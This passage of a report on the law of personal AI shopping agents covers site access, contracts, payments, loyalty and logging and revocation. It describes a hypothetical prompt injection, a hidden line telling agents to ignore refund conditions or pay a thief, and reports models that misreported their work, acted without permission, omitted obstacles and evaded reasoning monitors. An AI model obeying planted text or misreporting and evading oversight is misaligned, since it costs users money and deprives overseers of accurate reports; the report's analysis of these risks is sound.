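Amazon argues that a site's owner is best placed to guard against the mistakes of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". The fear has some basis, because an agent hijacked by a prompt injection can do damage inside an account, and the site may have to handle the refunds and the customer's complaint. Amazon also compares agents with food delivery apps, which identify themselves and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

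The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app lists the restaurant in its own app and sells to the public, whereas Lena's agent shops for Lena, much as a human assistant would. Unlike a human assistant, though, the agent's maker serves several million people at once and keeps all their logins in its data centre.

Amazon has a commercial motive too. Perplexity told the court that Amazon cared less about security than about losing shoppers who look at advertisements. FindLaw reports that Amazon denied this and said the agent made shopping worse. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars from advertising and has its own shopping assistant, so its judgment about which outside agents are dangerous can't be neutral.

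Amazon's strongest argument is that agents should identify themselves, because a site that recognizes an agent can restrict it without locking out the user. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to ban, which gives its maker a good reason not to disclose it. A duty to disclose would be much easier to defend if sites couldn't refuse agents just to avoid competition. Courts can't create that compromise under the CFAA, because it only lets them decide whether access was unauthorized.

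### What a site can still do

A site that loses under the CFAA can still sue for breach of contract. In *hiQ*, LinkedIn failed to persuade the Ninth Circuit that collecting public profiles was hacking, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages, according to Ropes & Gray.

Contract law is harder to use against an agent's maker, because Amazon's conditions bind the customers who accepted them. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity or Meta had also accepted the conditions, for example by opening an account, or had wrongly encouraged customers to break them.

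Ropes & Gray also mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone's property, here the site's servers. In California, a site claiming trespass generally has to show some harm to its computers or how they work. An agent booking a hotel room causes no such harm, but a million agents checking prices every minute might.

Goldman points to *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which RMG supplied ticket brokers with software that quickly bought scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, and RMG helped by relaying their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster couldn't easily block them. Ticketmaster won on several grounds. A court could treat an agent's maker similarly if the maker did more than supply a tool, and Goldman warns that the point at which this happens is "undefined and currently invisible".

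Sites can also block agents without going to court. The mildest method is a robots.txt file, which lists the automated visitors a site doesn't want but relies on them to comply voluntarily. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added "ChatGPT-User", the program ChatGPT uses to fetch a live page for a user, to its file. Stronger methods include limiting the number of requests, checking for inhuman patterns of clicking, and blocking every computer in a particular data centre. Blocking a data centre works much better against Muse than against Comet, whose requests come from millions of home connections.

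A technical block can also improve the site's legal position by making it easier to argue that the gate was down. If Meta disguised Muse to get past Amazon's block, it would be repeating what Power Ventures did when it changed its internet address.

#### Lena's own risk

If Lena is the one accessing the site, she is also the one breaking its rules. A prosecution under the CFAA seems very unlikely. She has a valid account, and under *Van Buren* people who are allowed into a system don't violate the CFAA just by using it in a way its owner dislikes. Her position would be worse if the site closed her account and she had the agent open another under a false name.

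The practical risk is to the user's account. Amazon's notice to Muse users addresses customers and cites conditions they accepted. A site that can't easily sue Meta can still suspend Lena, and she might lose her saved bookings or loyalty points. Goldman also worries about every site writing its own rules on agents, because people can't research their permission to visit each site they use. Lena won't read the conditions of 40 hotel sites before asking her agent to compare them. The agent is better placed to read them, and a careful one would tell her that a site forbids agents before it signs in with her account.

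### Other courts and countries

The August ruling binds only the federal courts of the Ninth Circuit. Other appeals courts may disagree with it, and Congress could change the statute.

It is unclear whether any court outside the United States has decided who is accessing a website when an AI agent visits it, but the wording of other countries' laws suggests that the answers could differ. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to get unauthorized access to data. A company that sends instructions to Lena's browser causes it to perform functions, so the route of the traffic would probably matter less than it did in California. The dispute would then be over whether Lena's consent or the site's counts as authorization.

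European Union law requires member states to punish intentional access without right if the intruder bypasses a security measure, though they may exempt minor cases. It isn't clear that an agent that signs in with Lena's valid password has bypassed one. A site may again do better to rely on contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a case about a price-comparison website for flights, the EU's Court of Justice held that database law doesn't stop a site from restricting the use of its data by contract if neither copyright nor the special database right protects the data.

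## When the agent's purchases and promises bind the user

Suppose Lena tells her agent to buy a refundable flight home for under €300. It buys a non-refundable one for €290, her plans change two days later, and the airline refuses to return the money. Contract law determines whether she has to keep the ticket, while payment law determines, based on different facts, whether her bank has to refund her.

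### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, under the principal's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American case law that courts often follow. An agent can change the principal's legal position. For example, if a property manager signs a lease for an owner, the owner becomes the landlord.

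An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing each step. Legislators adopted the term in the 1990s, when a typical example was a bookseller's website that confirmed orders automatically. An electronic agent is a tool, and what it does counts as the act of whoever uses it. Lena's AI agent is an electronic agent in this sense, even though the property manager is also called an "agent".

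### Actual and apparent authority

A human agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. This authority usually extends beyond explicit instructions. Desai and Riedl imagine a manager who gives an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. The document has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and the manager doesn't say how to send it. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although other carriers charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to spend the $150, because the choice is reasonable given the urgency and the lack of directions.

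Apparent authority depends on whether the principal's words or actions led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Under California's civil code, which Vondran Legal quotes, a principal can also create this belief through carelessness. An impostor can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to represent someone.

If Lena had sent a human assistant to buy the ticket, he would have had no actual authority to choose a non-refundable fare. But he would probably have had apparent authority, because he had her airline login and card, and the airline didn't know that she wanted only a refundable fare. The contract would therefore bind her, and she could claim her loss from him. If the airline had known, she could have rejected the ticket, unless she later approved the purchase, for instance by taking the flight.

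### Why the law treats software as an instrument

The Restatement's comment on software, which Kolt (2026) quotes, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and rules out treating them as agents. According to Desai and Riedl, agency law fits software badly because a program can't consent to the relationship and isn't deterred from misbehaving, as human agents are, by fear of a lawsuit or lost pay.

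The comment qualifies its position with the words "at present", and Kolt thinks this leaves room for a different rule as technology advances. He also notes that the Restatement cites a single article in support and doesn't mention earlier scholars who disagreed. Some of them argue that agency law already deals with intelligent agents who depart from their instructions. Others would apply it by degrees, more readily to programs that act more independently.

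Simon Chesterman, another legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, makes the best objection to this. A principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law would release the user just when a program had got out of control. The airline would then have a claim against a program with no money. If the law treats the program as a tool, the airline can at least hold the user to the bargain.

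The August ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity also treated an AI assistant as its user's tool, though only under an anti-hacking law. The legal blog Internet Cases suggests that courts in such disputes implicitly consider how specifically the human defined the goal.

### The rules on automated contracts

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 14, which Texas enacted as *Automated Transaction* in its Business and Commerce Code, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Lena therefore can't escape the purchase just because she was asleep. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law.

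Section 10 deals with mistakes. The version in the West Virginia Code's *Effect of change or error* contains two specific rules:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can reject an erroneous message which the procedure would have caught.
- An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel its effect if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it.

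All other cases fall under the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. The second rule was designed for someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website. A shop can avoid the rule by showing a confirmation page before the order goes through.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract in interstate or foreign commerce can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable and has no rule for mistaken purchases, so other law has to settle both.

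The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide explaining each article (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no effect until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected.

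Identifying that person can take some judgment when a company such as Meta runs the system. The guide lists relevant factors, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. Meta controls most of how Muse works, but Lena has the stronger link to the purchase because she asked for the flight and would take it.

Article 8, which is optional, prevents the other party from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This protects users from bizarre results but does not let them cancel a purchase just because they regret it.

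The European Union has no equivalent statute, so national contract law still decides Lena's case there. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in 2025 the European Commission was considering whether to adopt the UN model law or produce recommendations and voluntary contract terms. That year the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for businesses, which the institute had not approved as of May.

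### The non-refundable ticket

Suppose first that nobody interfered and the agent misread the fare conditions. Under UETA, Lena has a contract with the airline. Section 10's rule for individuals doesn't help her, because her program made the error. Even if a court treated the error as hers, the rule wouldn't help if the airline's site displayed the fare conditions before payment, as it probably did. It wouldn't matter that only the agent had processed them.

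Lena's remaining argument is that the purchase was a mistake. In the United States, when only one party was mistaken, that party can sometimes cancel the contract if enforcing it would be unconscionable, or if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The airline received an ordinary order at its advertised price. Lena had also chosen to let software buy the ticket, so a court could easily conclude that she had accepted the risk of an error.

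The UN model law leads to the same result. Article 7 attributes the purchase to Lena, and Article 8 doesn't release her because the airline had no way of knowing that she wanted a refundable fare. She probably couldn't call the error unexpected either, because Muse's users know, or should know, that an AI agent sometimes misreads a page.

Suppose a travel blog contained a hidden line telling AI agents to ignore refund conditions, and Lena's agent followed it. She would have a better argument under UETA, which attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was that person's act. She could say that the order was the act of whoever wrote the hidden line, as if a hacker had taken over her computer. The airline would answer that the order came from her own program, which she had started and given a card. I think the airline would usually win if it knew nothing about the blog, because Lena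 chose the tool and the airline had no chance to detect the problem.

The result changes if the airline planted the line itself, because it then caused the mistake and can hardly insist on the contract. UNCITRAL's guide confirms that Article 8 covers interference by third parties, but the seller's knowledge still matters. If a stranger hid the line in a review on the airline's site, Lena would have to argue that the airline should have found it. That argument would be stronger once the airline had received a few complaints.

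The table gives the likely outcomes.

| Rule | The agent misread the fare | A stranger planted the instruction | The airline planted the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA | Lena keeps the ticket | She probably keeps it, but can dispute that the order was her act | She can probably cancel for mistake or fraud |
| E-SIGN | Valid if the order is attributable to her | State law decides whether it is | State law on mistake or fraud decides |
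| UN model law without Article 8 | The order is hers | The order is hers, though national law may still help | The order is hers, but national law on fraud may release her |
| UN model law with Article 8 | The airline can rely on the order | The airline can rely on it unless it should have known | The airline cannot rely on it |

Consumer law may help more than any of these rules. For flights to or from the United States, an airline must generally let customers hold a reservation or cancel it without penalty for 24 hours if they book at least a week before departure. Lena could have cancelled without penalty if her agent had reported the purchase clearly and she had noticed the error that evening. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases doesn't cover airline tickets.

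Lena might also claim her loss from the agent's maker. The UN model law leaves such claims to other law. Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do, although consumer law may limit these disclaimers. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, won't help with a wasted fare because they don't compensate purely financial loss.

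### Promises in conversation

An agent can also commit its user by writing a message. Matt Robb's agent, Muse, agreed with a buyer on a price for his keyboard, then sent the buyer Robb's address. If Muse was Robb's tool, its acceptance counted as his, and he probably had a contract with the buyer even though he had never read the conversation.

The same principle applies to companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to pay, suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot only gave information, but the case shows that a company can expect little sympathy if it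 tries to disclaim responsibility for its software.

Some agents, such as those of Manus Cue, have their own names and e-mail addresses, so a landlord may not realize that "Alex" is a program, or whom it represents. When a human agent hides the principal's existence or identity, the agent normally becomes a party to the contract too. Desai and Riedl explain that this rule gives the other side someone to rely on and encourages agents to disclose whom they represent. A program can't pay the rent, so the landlord can pursue only the hidden user. An agent should identify its user before it agrees to anything important.

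### When an American bank must refund a payment

A valid contract with the airline doesn't settle whether Lena's bank has to reimburse her. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

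If Lena loses her debit card and reports it within two business days of noticing, she can lose at most $50. If she waits longer, the limit rises to $500. If she also goes more than 60 days without reporting an unauthorized transfer shown on her bank statement, she may bear all the losses from later transfers that a report would have prevented.

These limits don't apply when a consumer gives someone a card, code or other means of access and that person takes more than the consumer allowed. The official commentary gives a family member and a co-worker as examples. The consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. Telling only the person is not enough, so by analogy Lena shouldn't rely on a message to her agent.

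Software isn't a "person" under the regulation, so either she initiated the payment for her ticket herself, using the agent as a tool, or her agent's provider initiated it after she had given the provider access to her account. The payment is authorized either way. She also got a seat on a flight, so it would be hard to say that she received no benefit.

The answer is less clear if a planted instruction makes the agent send $400 to a thief. Regulation E protects people whose card or login a thief obtains by fraud or robbery. It generally doesn't protect people who send the money themselves because a thief tricked them. A hijacked agent falls between these cases, because the thief gave the instruction but Lena's own agent carried it out with her credentials. Her claim seems stronger than that of someone who personally approved a payment to a swindler, but the bank could reply that she chose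 to give the agent access.

A separate rule for credit cards, Regulation Z, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. If a court applied this rule to an agent, Lena's decision to save her card with the agent could count against her even if it ignored her instructions.

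### Amount and payee in the European Union

European law focuses on the moment of payment. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) normally requires strong customer authentication when someone pays online. The customer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

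For an online payment, the resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, and the customer must be able to see both. If either changes after Lena approves, the code no longer works. This strongly protects her against an agent that shows her €290 for the airline and then tries to send €900 to someone else.

This rule doesn't protect her from the wrong fare. The glasses on which she approved her hotel showed a name and an amount, the two facts the rule covers. She could authenticate the €290 payment without learning that the ticket was non-refundable.

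A standing grant doesn't satisfy the rule either. If Lena lets her agent spend up to €300 with any airline, she hasn't approved a particular amount or payee, so the agent must ask her at the time of payment unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover some payments under €30, payees on a list of trusted recipients she keeps with her bank, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee.

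A seller can also charge a card later under an earlier agreement, as hotels do for the minibar. Lena can reclaim such a payment within eight weeks if she didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A €290 charge under a €300 limit would be very unlikely to qualify.

Lena's agent could get around the check by entering her password and reading the bank's code from her messages, but this could make her liable for far more than the usual €50. Customers must take reasonable steps to protect their security details, and a bank might call letting an agent use them this way gross negligence. The bank would still need more evidence than a correct login, which doesn't by itself prove that she authorized a payment.

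The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation. The Commission proposed them in June 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. The regulation has a transition period of more than a year after formal adoption, so PSD2 still governs Lena's payments. The agreement includes refunds for customers deceived by criminals who pose as their bank. It's not obvious that these refunds would help when the criminal deceives the customer's software instead.

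### Access to bank data

An agent might check Lena's bank balance before it buys anything. Open banking rules let customers share such data with other companies. In the EU, a company that offers to read people's payment accounts must register with a regulator, and one that starts payments directly from those accounts needs a fuller authorization. Meta would need to meet these requirements or work with a company that does. Paying with a saved card doesn't raise the same issue.

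In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers, and any agent or representative acting for them, a right to the consumers' financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in 2024 that would have made banks share this data for free with companies their customers had authorized. Banks sued, the bureau changed its position under new leadership, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while it prepared a replacement.

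On 5 August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing the CFPB's new open-banking proposal, according to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026) reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on charging companies for data access. On 14 August, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expected a lawsuit from either the banks or the financial technology companies, depending on the details of the fees.

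Fees could make it expensive for an agent to check a balance every hour. The definition of "representative" may matter more. In 2025 the bureau asked for comments on who should qualify, and one possibility is to limit the term to people with a duty of loyalty to the consumer. An AI company that refused this duty might then lose the right to request its users' data.

### A signed mandate

New payment protocols try to record what the user wanted as well as what the agent paid. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 with dozens of payment and technology companies. It relies on mandates, which are digital records that the user signs with a cryptographic key. In the first version, a purchase works roughly like this:

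1. Lena signs an intent mandate that describes the flight she wants and sets an expiry time. It has an optional field for requiring a refundable purchase.
2. Her agent finds a flight, and the airline signs a cart stating the price and what it is selling.
3. If Lena is available, she checks the cart and signs it. If she is not, the agent can go ahead on the basis of her intent mandate.
4. The card network and her bank receive a payment mandate, which indicates that an agent was involved and whether she was present.

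This comes close to the proof of consent that OAuth lacks. It could also change the legal result for Lena's ticket. If the airline received an intent mandate marked "refundable" and still sold her agent a non-refundable fare, it would have reason to know of the mistake. That fact was missing when she tried to cancel under the law of mistake and Article 8 of the UN model law.

The benefit depends on the airline receiving and checking the intent mandate. A computer can easily compare a refundability field with a fare, but a wish such as "nothing too early" needs interpretation, and a model may get it wrong. A planted instruction could also influence the agent when it drafts the mandate for Lena to sign. If the agent has access to her signing key, the signature is little proof that she approved the mandate.

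OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a simpler mechanism in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, which can use a payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount. A token with a €300 limit would stop a €450 purchase, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying a non-refundable fare within that limit. Neither protocol changes the law by itself. In the EU, an intent mandate that allows any airline to charge up to €300 still doesn't count as approval of a specific amount and payee.

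### Commissions and loyalty

A human agent must put the principal's interests first and may not secretly profit from the principal's business. If a travel agent acting for Lena took a hidden €20 from an airline for choosing its flight, she could claim the money, even if the flight was good value. Desai and Riedl explain that this duty of loyalty means nobody has to list everything an agent may not do. Lena can allow a commission, but only if the agent discloses the important facts and deals with her honestly.

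Meta says it plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. An advantage over advertising is that Meta can earn money by completing a purchase Lena wants instead of selling her attention. But it also gives Meta an interest in which purchase she makes. Suppose one airline offers a €280 flight and pays a 1% commission, while another offers a similar flight for €290 and pays 5%. Meta would earn €2.80 from the first and €14.50 from the second. If Muse booked the second, Lena would pay €10 more and might never find out why.

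A uniform percentage would remove most of that difference, but Muse would still earn more from shops that pay commission than from those that don't, and nothing when it advises Lena to stay with a friend. None of this shows that Meta steers users towards expensive purchases, but the duty of loyalty exists to control this sort of conflict. The plan is public, so the commission is less of a secret, but Lena still isn't told what Meta earns on a particular ticket.

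The law treats Muse as Lena's tool, so she is responsible for what it buys, as a principal would be. It is uncertain whether Meta owes her an agent's duty of loyalty, because supplying a tool doesn't automatically make a company its customer's agent.

Desai and Riedl argue that computer science's current theory of agents lacks the duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. They want developers to make these duties part of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Kolt likewise connects loyalty with acting in users' best interests and seeking their consent where appropriate.

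One objection is that a program can't be loyal in the legal sense, since it has no interests of its own to put aside. That is a good reason to place the duty on a company, but several may be involved. One may train the model, another run the agent and a third supply the shopping results. If each owes only a vague duty, Lena may struggle to show which one failed her. The company that offers her the agent and receives the commission seems the right one to hold responsible, and it can settle the cost with its suppliers.

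A business also has duties to its shareholders. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this as an objection to a proposal to impose similar duties on companies such as Facebook. A lawyer can make money while remaining loyal to clients, but a platform that earns more when its users spend more has a conflict of interest built into its business model. A broad duty might therefore mean little in practice, because the company could interpret it in its own favour.

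Loyalty to users can also harm other people. An agent devoted only to Lena might lie to a hotel to get her a discount or buy up scarce tickets for her to resell. Kolt therefore thinks agents should also serve wider social interests. That is a sensible reason to limit what Lena can ask for, but it would not justify choosing the airline that pays Meta more.

A narrow duty would avoid many of these difficulties. The law could forbid the provider to let its commission affect which offers the agent chooses, and require it to show the commission beside the price when asking the user for approval. A regulator could test compliance by sending the same request many times, changing only the commissions, and checking whether the agent bought different flights.

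## Keeping watch: logs, revocation and the lost device

Oversight of a personal agent means being able to see what it has done, stop what it is doing, and end its right to act for the user. A regulator could compare thousands of purchases to find out whether agents favour certain shops, but Lena mainly needs to know what her own agent did on Monday and how to stop it now that her phone is missing. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. Lena might see in a log that her agent is buying the wrong ticket but have no way to stop it, and even if she could, stopping it wouldn't remove its permissions.

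### What a log entry should hold

A useful log entry names the user, the agent, the device, the grant that allowed the action, the action and its result, along with the time. The entry for Lena's hotel might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 12:04 |
| User | Lena |
| Agent | Her travel agent program, with its version and the model it used |
| Device | Ran on the provider's computer, approval given on Lena's glasses |
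| Grant | One payment of €280 to this hotel |
| Action | Booked a room at the non-refundable rate |
| Result | The hotel's confirmation number and the bank's acceptance of the payment |

The device field is especially important when an agent runs on several machines. If the log shows a payment approved on Lena's phone at 19:20 on Monday, she can tell that someone else approved it, because the phone was already missing. The grant field separates purchases she approved individually from those the agent made under a standing limit.

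The log should also link to the user's original request. South points out that a click in an ordinary app is a clear record of what the user wanted, whereas an agent may have to interpret a forwarded email, a photo of an invoice or a spoken instruction. If Lena disputes a booking, her sentence from Sunday evening is better evidence than the agent's interpretation of it.

Such a detailed log is itself sensitive. It can record that the agent opened a message from Lena's clinic without including the message.

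### Why the model should not write the log

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026, the day before it presented dots, that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had been aiming for an October debut. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe.

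OpenAI said it made the decision because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, but Zeff wrote that the company would instead work on the safety of future models.

Exceeding instructions and misreporting actions each make the other more harmful. A user can object if an agent accurately reports that it exceeded its instructions, but if it misreports what it did, the user may not find out until the bill arrives. Suppose Lena asks her agent to cancel a duplicate hotel booking, the hotel refuses, and the agent tells her that the duplicate is "dealt with". A log written by the model would probably contain the same claim, but one written by the surrounding program would contain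 the hotel's refusal.

Newer models have a similar weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. These results come from OpenAI's November safety report, the highlights of which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception", apparently its name for these omissions.

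Reading the model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for a log either. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose its value soon where it matters most, but thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

A log written outside the model can still be altered by someone who takes over the device. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry gets a short fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

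hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is entry number n, hₙ is its fingerprint, and H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. If an intruder changes entry 40, its fingerprint and all later ones change too. Lena's phone could send the latest fingerprint to another device every evening, so she could detect changes to older entries. If the intruder prevented the program from recording an action, the fingerprints wouldn't help, and she would have to compare the log with her bank statement and the airline's records.

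### Who can read the log

The provider of a cloud-run agent keeps the log, so Lena can read it from any device where she can sign in. Liu and colleagues observed that Muse displays a label for each tool it uses, with an activity log behind the labels. People with a dot can inspect the dot's cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

Other people may be able to read it as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors all tool-using work in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra, the model on which it launched dots. In a company workspace, the employer may also have access to records, and a court can order a provider to hand them over. Monitoring can protect Lena, for example by detecting that someone has hijacked her agent while she is asleep. But the encrypted machine that Meta has promised for Muse would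 make monitoring harder, because the company couldn't read the data to look for signs of trouble unless its monitor ran inside the machine.

An agent that runs on a device keeps its log there. In nanoMuse, the permission gate records every decision in a log that the user can open. When the agent operates a computer's screen, it also saves a screenshot of each step with the action drawn on it. Liu and colleagues first built a live picture like the one in Muse, but dropped it because users couldn't review it later. Anyone who can unlock or administer the device may be able to read these records.

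The disadvantage on Monday evening is that, if Lena's agent ran on her phone, the best record of what it was doing is on the missing phone.

### The lost phone, minute by minute

In a hypothetical example, Lena has device-run agents on her phone and her home laptop, each with its own connection to her mailbox. Access tokens last 60 minutes. The mail company checks only whether a token is genuine and unexpired. The laptop lost its internet connection at 9:00 on Monday and won't get it back until 9:00 on Thursday.

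- **18:40:** The phone's agent uses its refresh token to get a new access token, valid until 19:40.
- **18:50:** Lena leaves the phone in a taxi.
- **19:05:** The phone's agent starts a sub-agent, a second program that takes over part of a job. It runs on a travel company's server and watches Lena's mail for messages from airlines. It gets its own access token, valid until 20:05.
- **19:08:** Lena notices that the phone is missing.
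- **19:10:** She signs in to the mail company from her work laptop and removes the phone's agent from the list of connected programs. The company revokes the agent's refresh token.

An access token that the mail company does not check again keeps working for:

remaining time = time of issue + lifetime − time of revocation

If the result is negative, the token has already expired. For the phone, this gives 18:40 + 60 minutes − 19:10, or 30 minutes.

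| Program | Credential | What happens after 19:10 on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the phone | Refresh token | Stops working immediately |
| Agent on the phone | Access token from 18:40 | Works for 30 more minutes |
| Sub-agent | Access token from 19:05 | Works for 55 more minutes |
| Agent on the laptop, if Lena removed only the phone | Its own refresh token | Gets a new access token on Thursday and carries on |
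| Agent on the laptop, if she removed every connection | Expired access token and revoked refresh token | Cannot open the mailbox on Thursday |

Half an hour is long enough for someone with access to Lena's mailbox to ask an airline to reset her password and open the link that arrives. The sub-agent could keep its access for much longer than 55 minutes if it also received a refresh token and the mail company did not cancel that token along with the phone's. South recommends prompt revocation and a way to renew tokens during long tasks.

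Even if Lena revokes every mail connection, the laptop still holds her memory files, and it may be able to complete a hotel booking it prepared on Monday using only her saved card. She should therefore also cancel the agent's access to the card, and check the laptop's list of pending jobs before reconnecting it.

Lena may also find it harder to get into her mail account at 19:10 than the example suggests. Many services confirm a sign-in from a new computer by sending a code to the user's phone. Lena needs a printed backup code or a separate security key that she set up before losing the phone.

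#### If the agent runs in the cloud

The missing phone is then only a way to reach the agent. If it is unlocked, a stranger could ask the agent about Lena's medicine or approve a payment. Lena should sign the phone out of her account with the provider and pause the agent from her laptop. The agent's credentials for her mailbox were never on the phone, so she doesn't have to revoke its access unless the stranger may have used that access.

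A pause needs to cover everything the agent has started. According to the copy of Muse's instructions that Liu and colleagues read, Muse can leave scheduled jobs and small services running, and it can create sub-agents, which cannot create their own. A button that stops only the current conversation would leave Lena's fare search running. The same copy instructs Muse not to bypass a request to stop, pause or audit it. That instruction is useful, but the program around the model should also enforce the stop in case the model ignores it.

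While nanoMuse operates an Android phone, it displays a red "Stop" button on that phone's screen, so the taxi's next passenger could press it more easily than Lena could. If she has a dot, she would also have to change her passwords herself, since TechSpot reports that OpenAI leaves this to the user.

### How other services learn that a permission has ended

The 30-minute delay occurs because the mail company's servers accept each token without checking whether someone has cancelled it. With token introspection, which the IETF standardized in 2015, the mail server sends the token to the authorization server, which reports whether it is still active. If the mail company did this for every request, the phone's agent would lose access at 19:10 instead of 19:40.

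Checking every request takes time and creates more traffic, so services often save an answer for a few minutes. With a five-minute cache, the phone's agent could keep reading mail until 19:15 at the latest. Introspection also can't detect the loss itself. Between 18:50 and 19:10, it would have shown the token as active because Lena hadn't yet told anyone the phone was missing.

The company that manages the sign-in can also notify other services of events such as a cancelled session, a changed password or a device that no longer meets an employer's security rules. The OpenID Foundation finalized a standard for this, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, in 2025. Services subscribe to signed messages about these events, and each service decides how to respond.

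Microsoft offers a similar system for business accounts. Because it can cancel tokens early, it lets them last up to 28 hours, which makes the system more dependent on its cancellation messages. These can take up to 15 minutes to reach every service. If Lena's mail company used these figures, the phone's agent would normally lose access by 19:25. But if the message never arrived, the token from 18:40 on Monday could work until 22:40 on Tuesday.

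These notifications work better for employers than for Lena, because her airline, hotel and bank have no arrangement to warn each other. Google sends some security alerts to other companies whose apps accept a Google sign-in, but only for apps that have chosen to receive them.

#### Erasing the phone

Apple and Google let people erase a lost phone remotely. This removes the agent's memory files and credentials from the phone, but only after the phone connects to the internet, so a thief can delay the erasure indefinitely by keeping it offline. Erasing the phone also doesn't stop the sub-agent, cancel copied tokens, or alert the mail company.

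Lena should therefore revoke the credentials and lock the phone before she erases it. Once she erases an Android phone, she can no longer locate it through Google. If the only log is on the phone, she loses that too, but protecting several weeks of her history is usually worth the loss.

#### Deleting the account on a relay

Lena could also delete her account on the nanoMuse relay. Liu and colleagues write that this deletes everything the relay has stored except a hash, or scrambled fingerprint, of each revoked key. The relay keeps the hashes for 90 days so that a device that was offline can detect that the account has been deleted.

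Lena's laptop will reconnect after three days and get the message. If it had been offline for four months, the hashes would be gone. The relay should still reject its key as unknown, but could no longer return the reason. In both cases the laptop keeps its memory files and its connection to her mailbox. The mail company issued the mailbox credential, so the relay cannot cancel it.

### Powers of attorney

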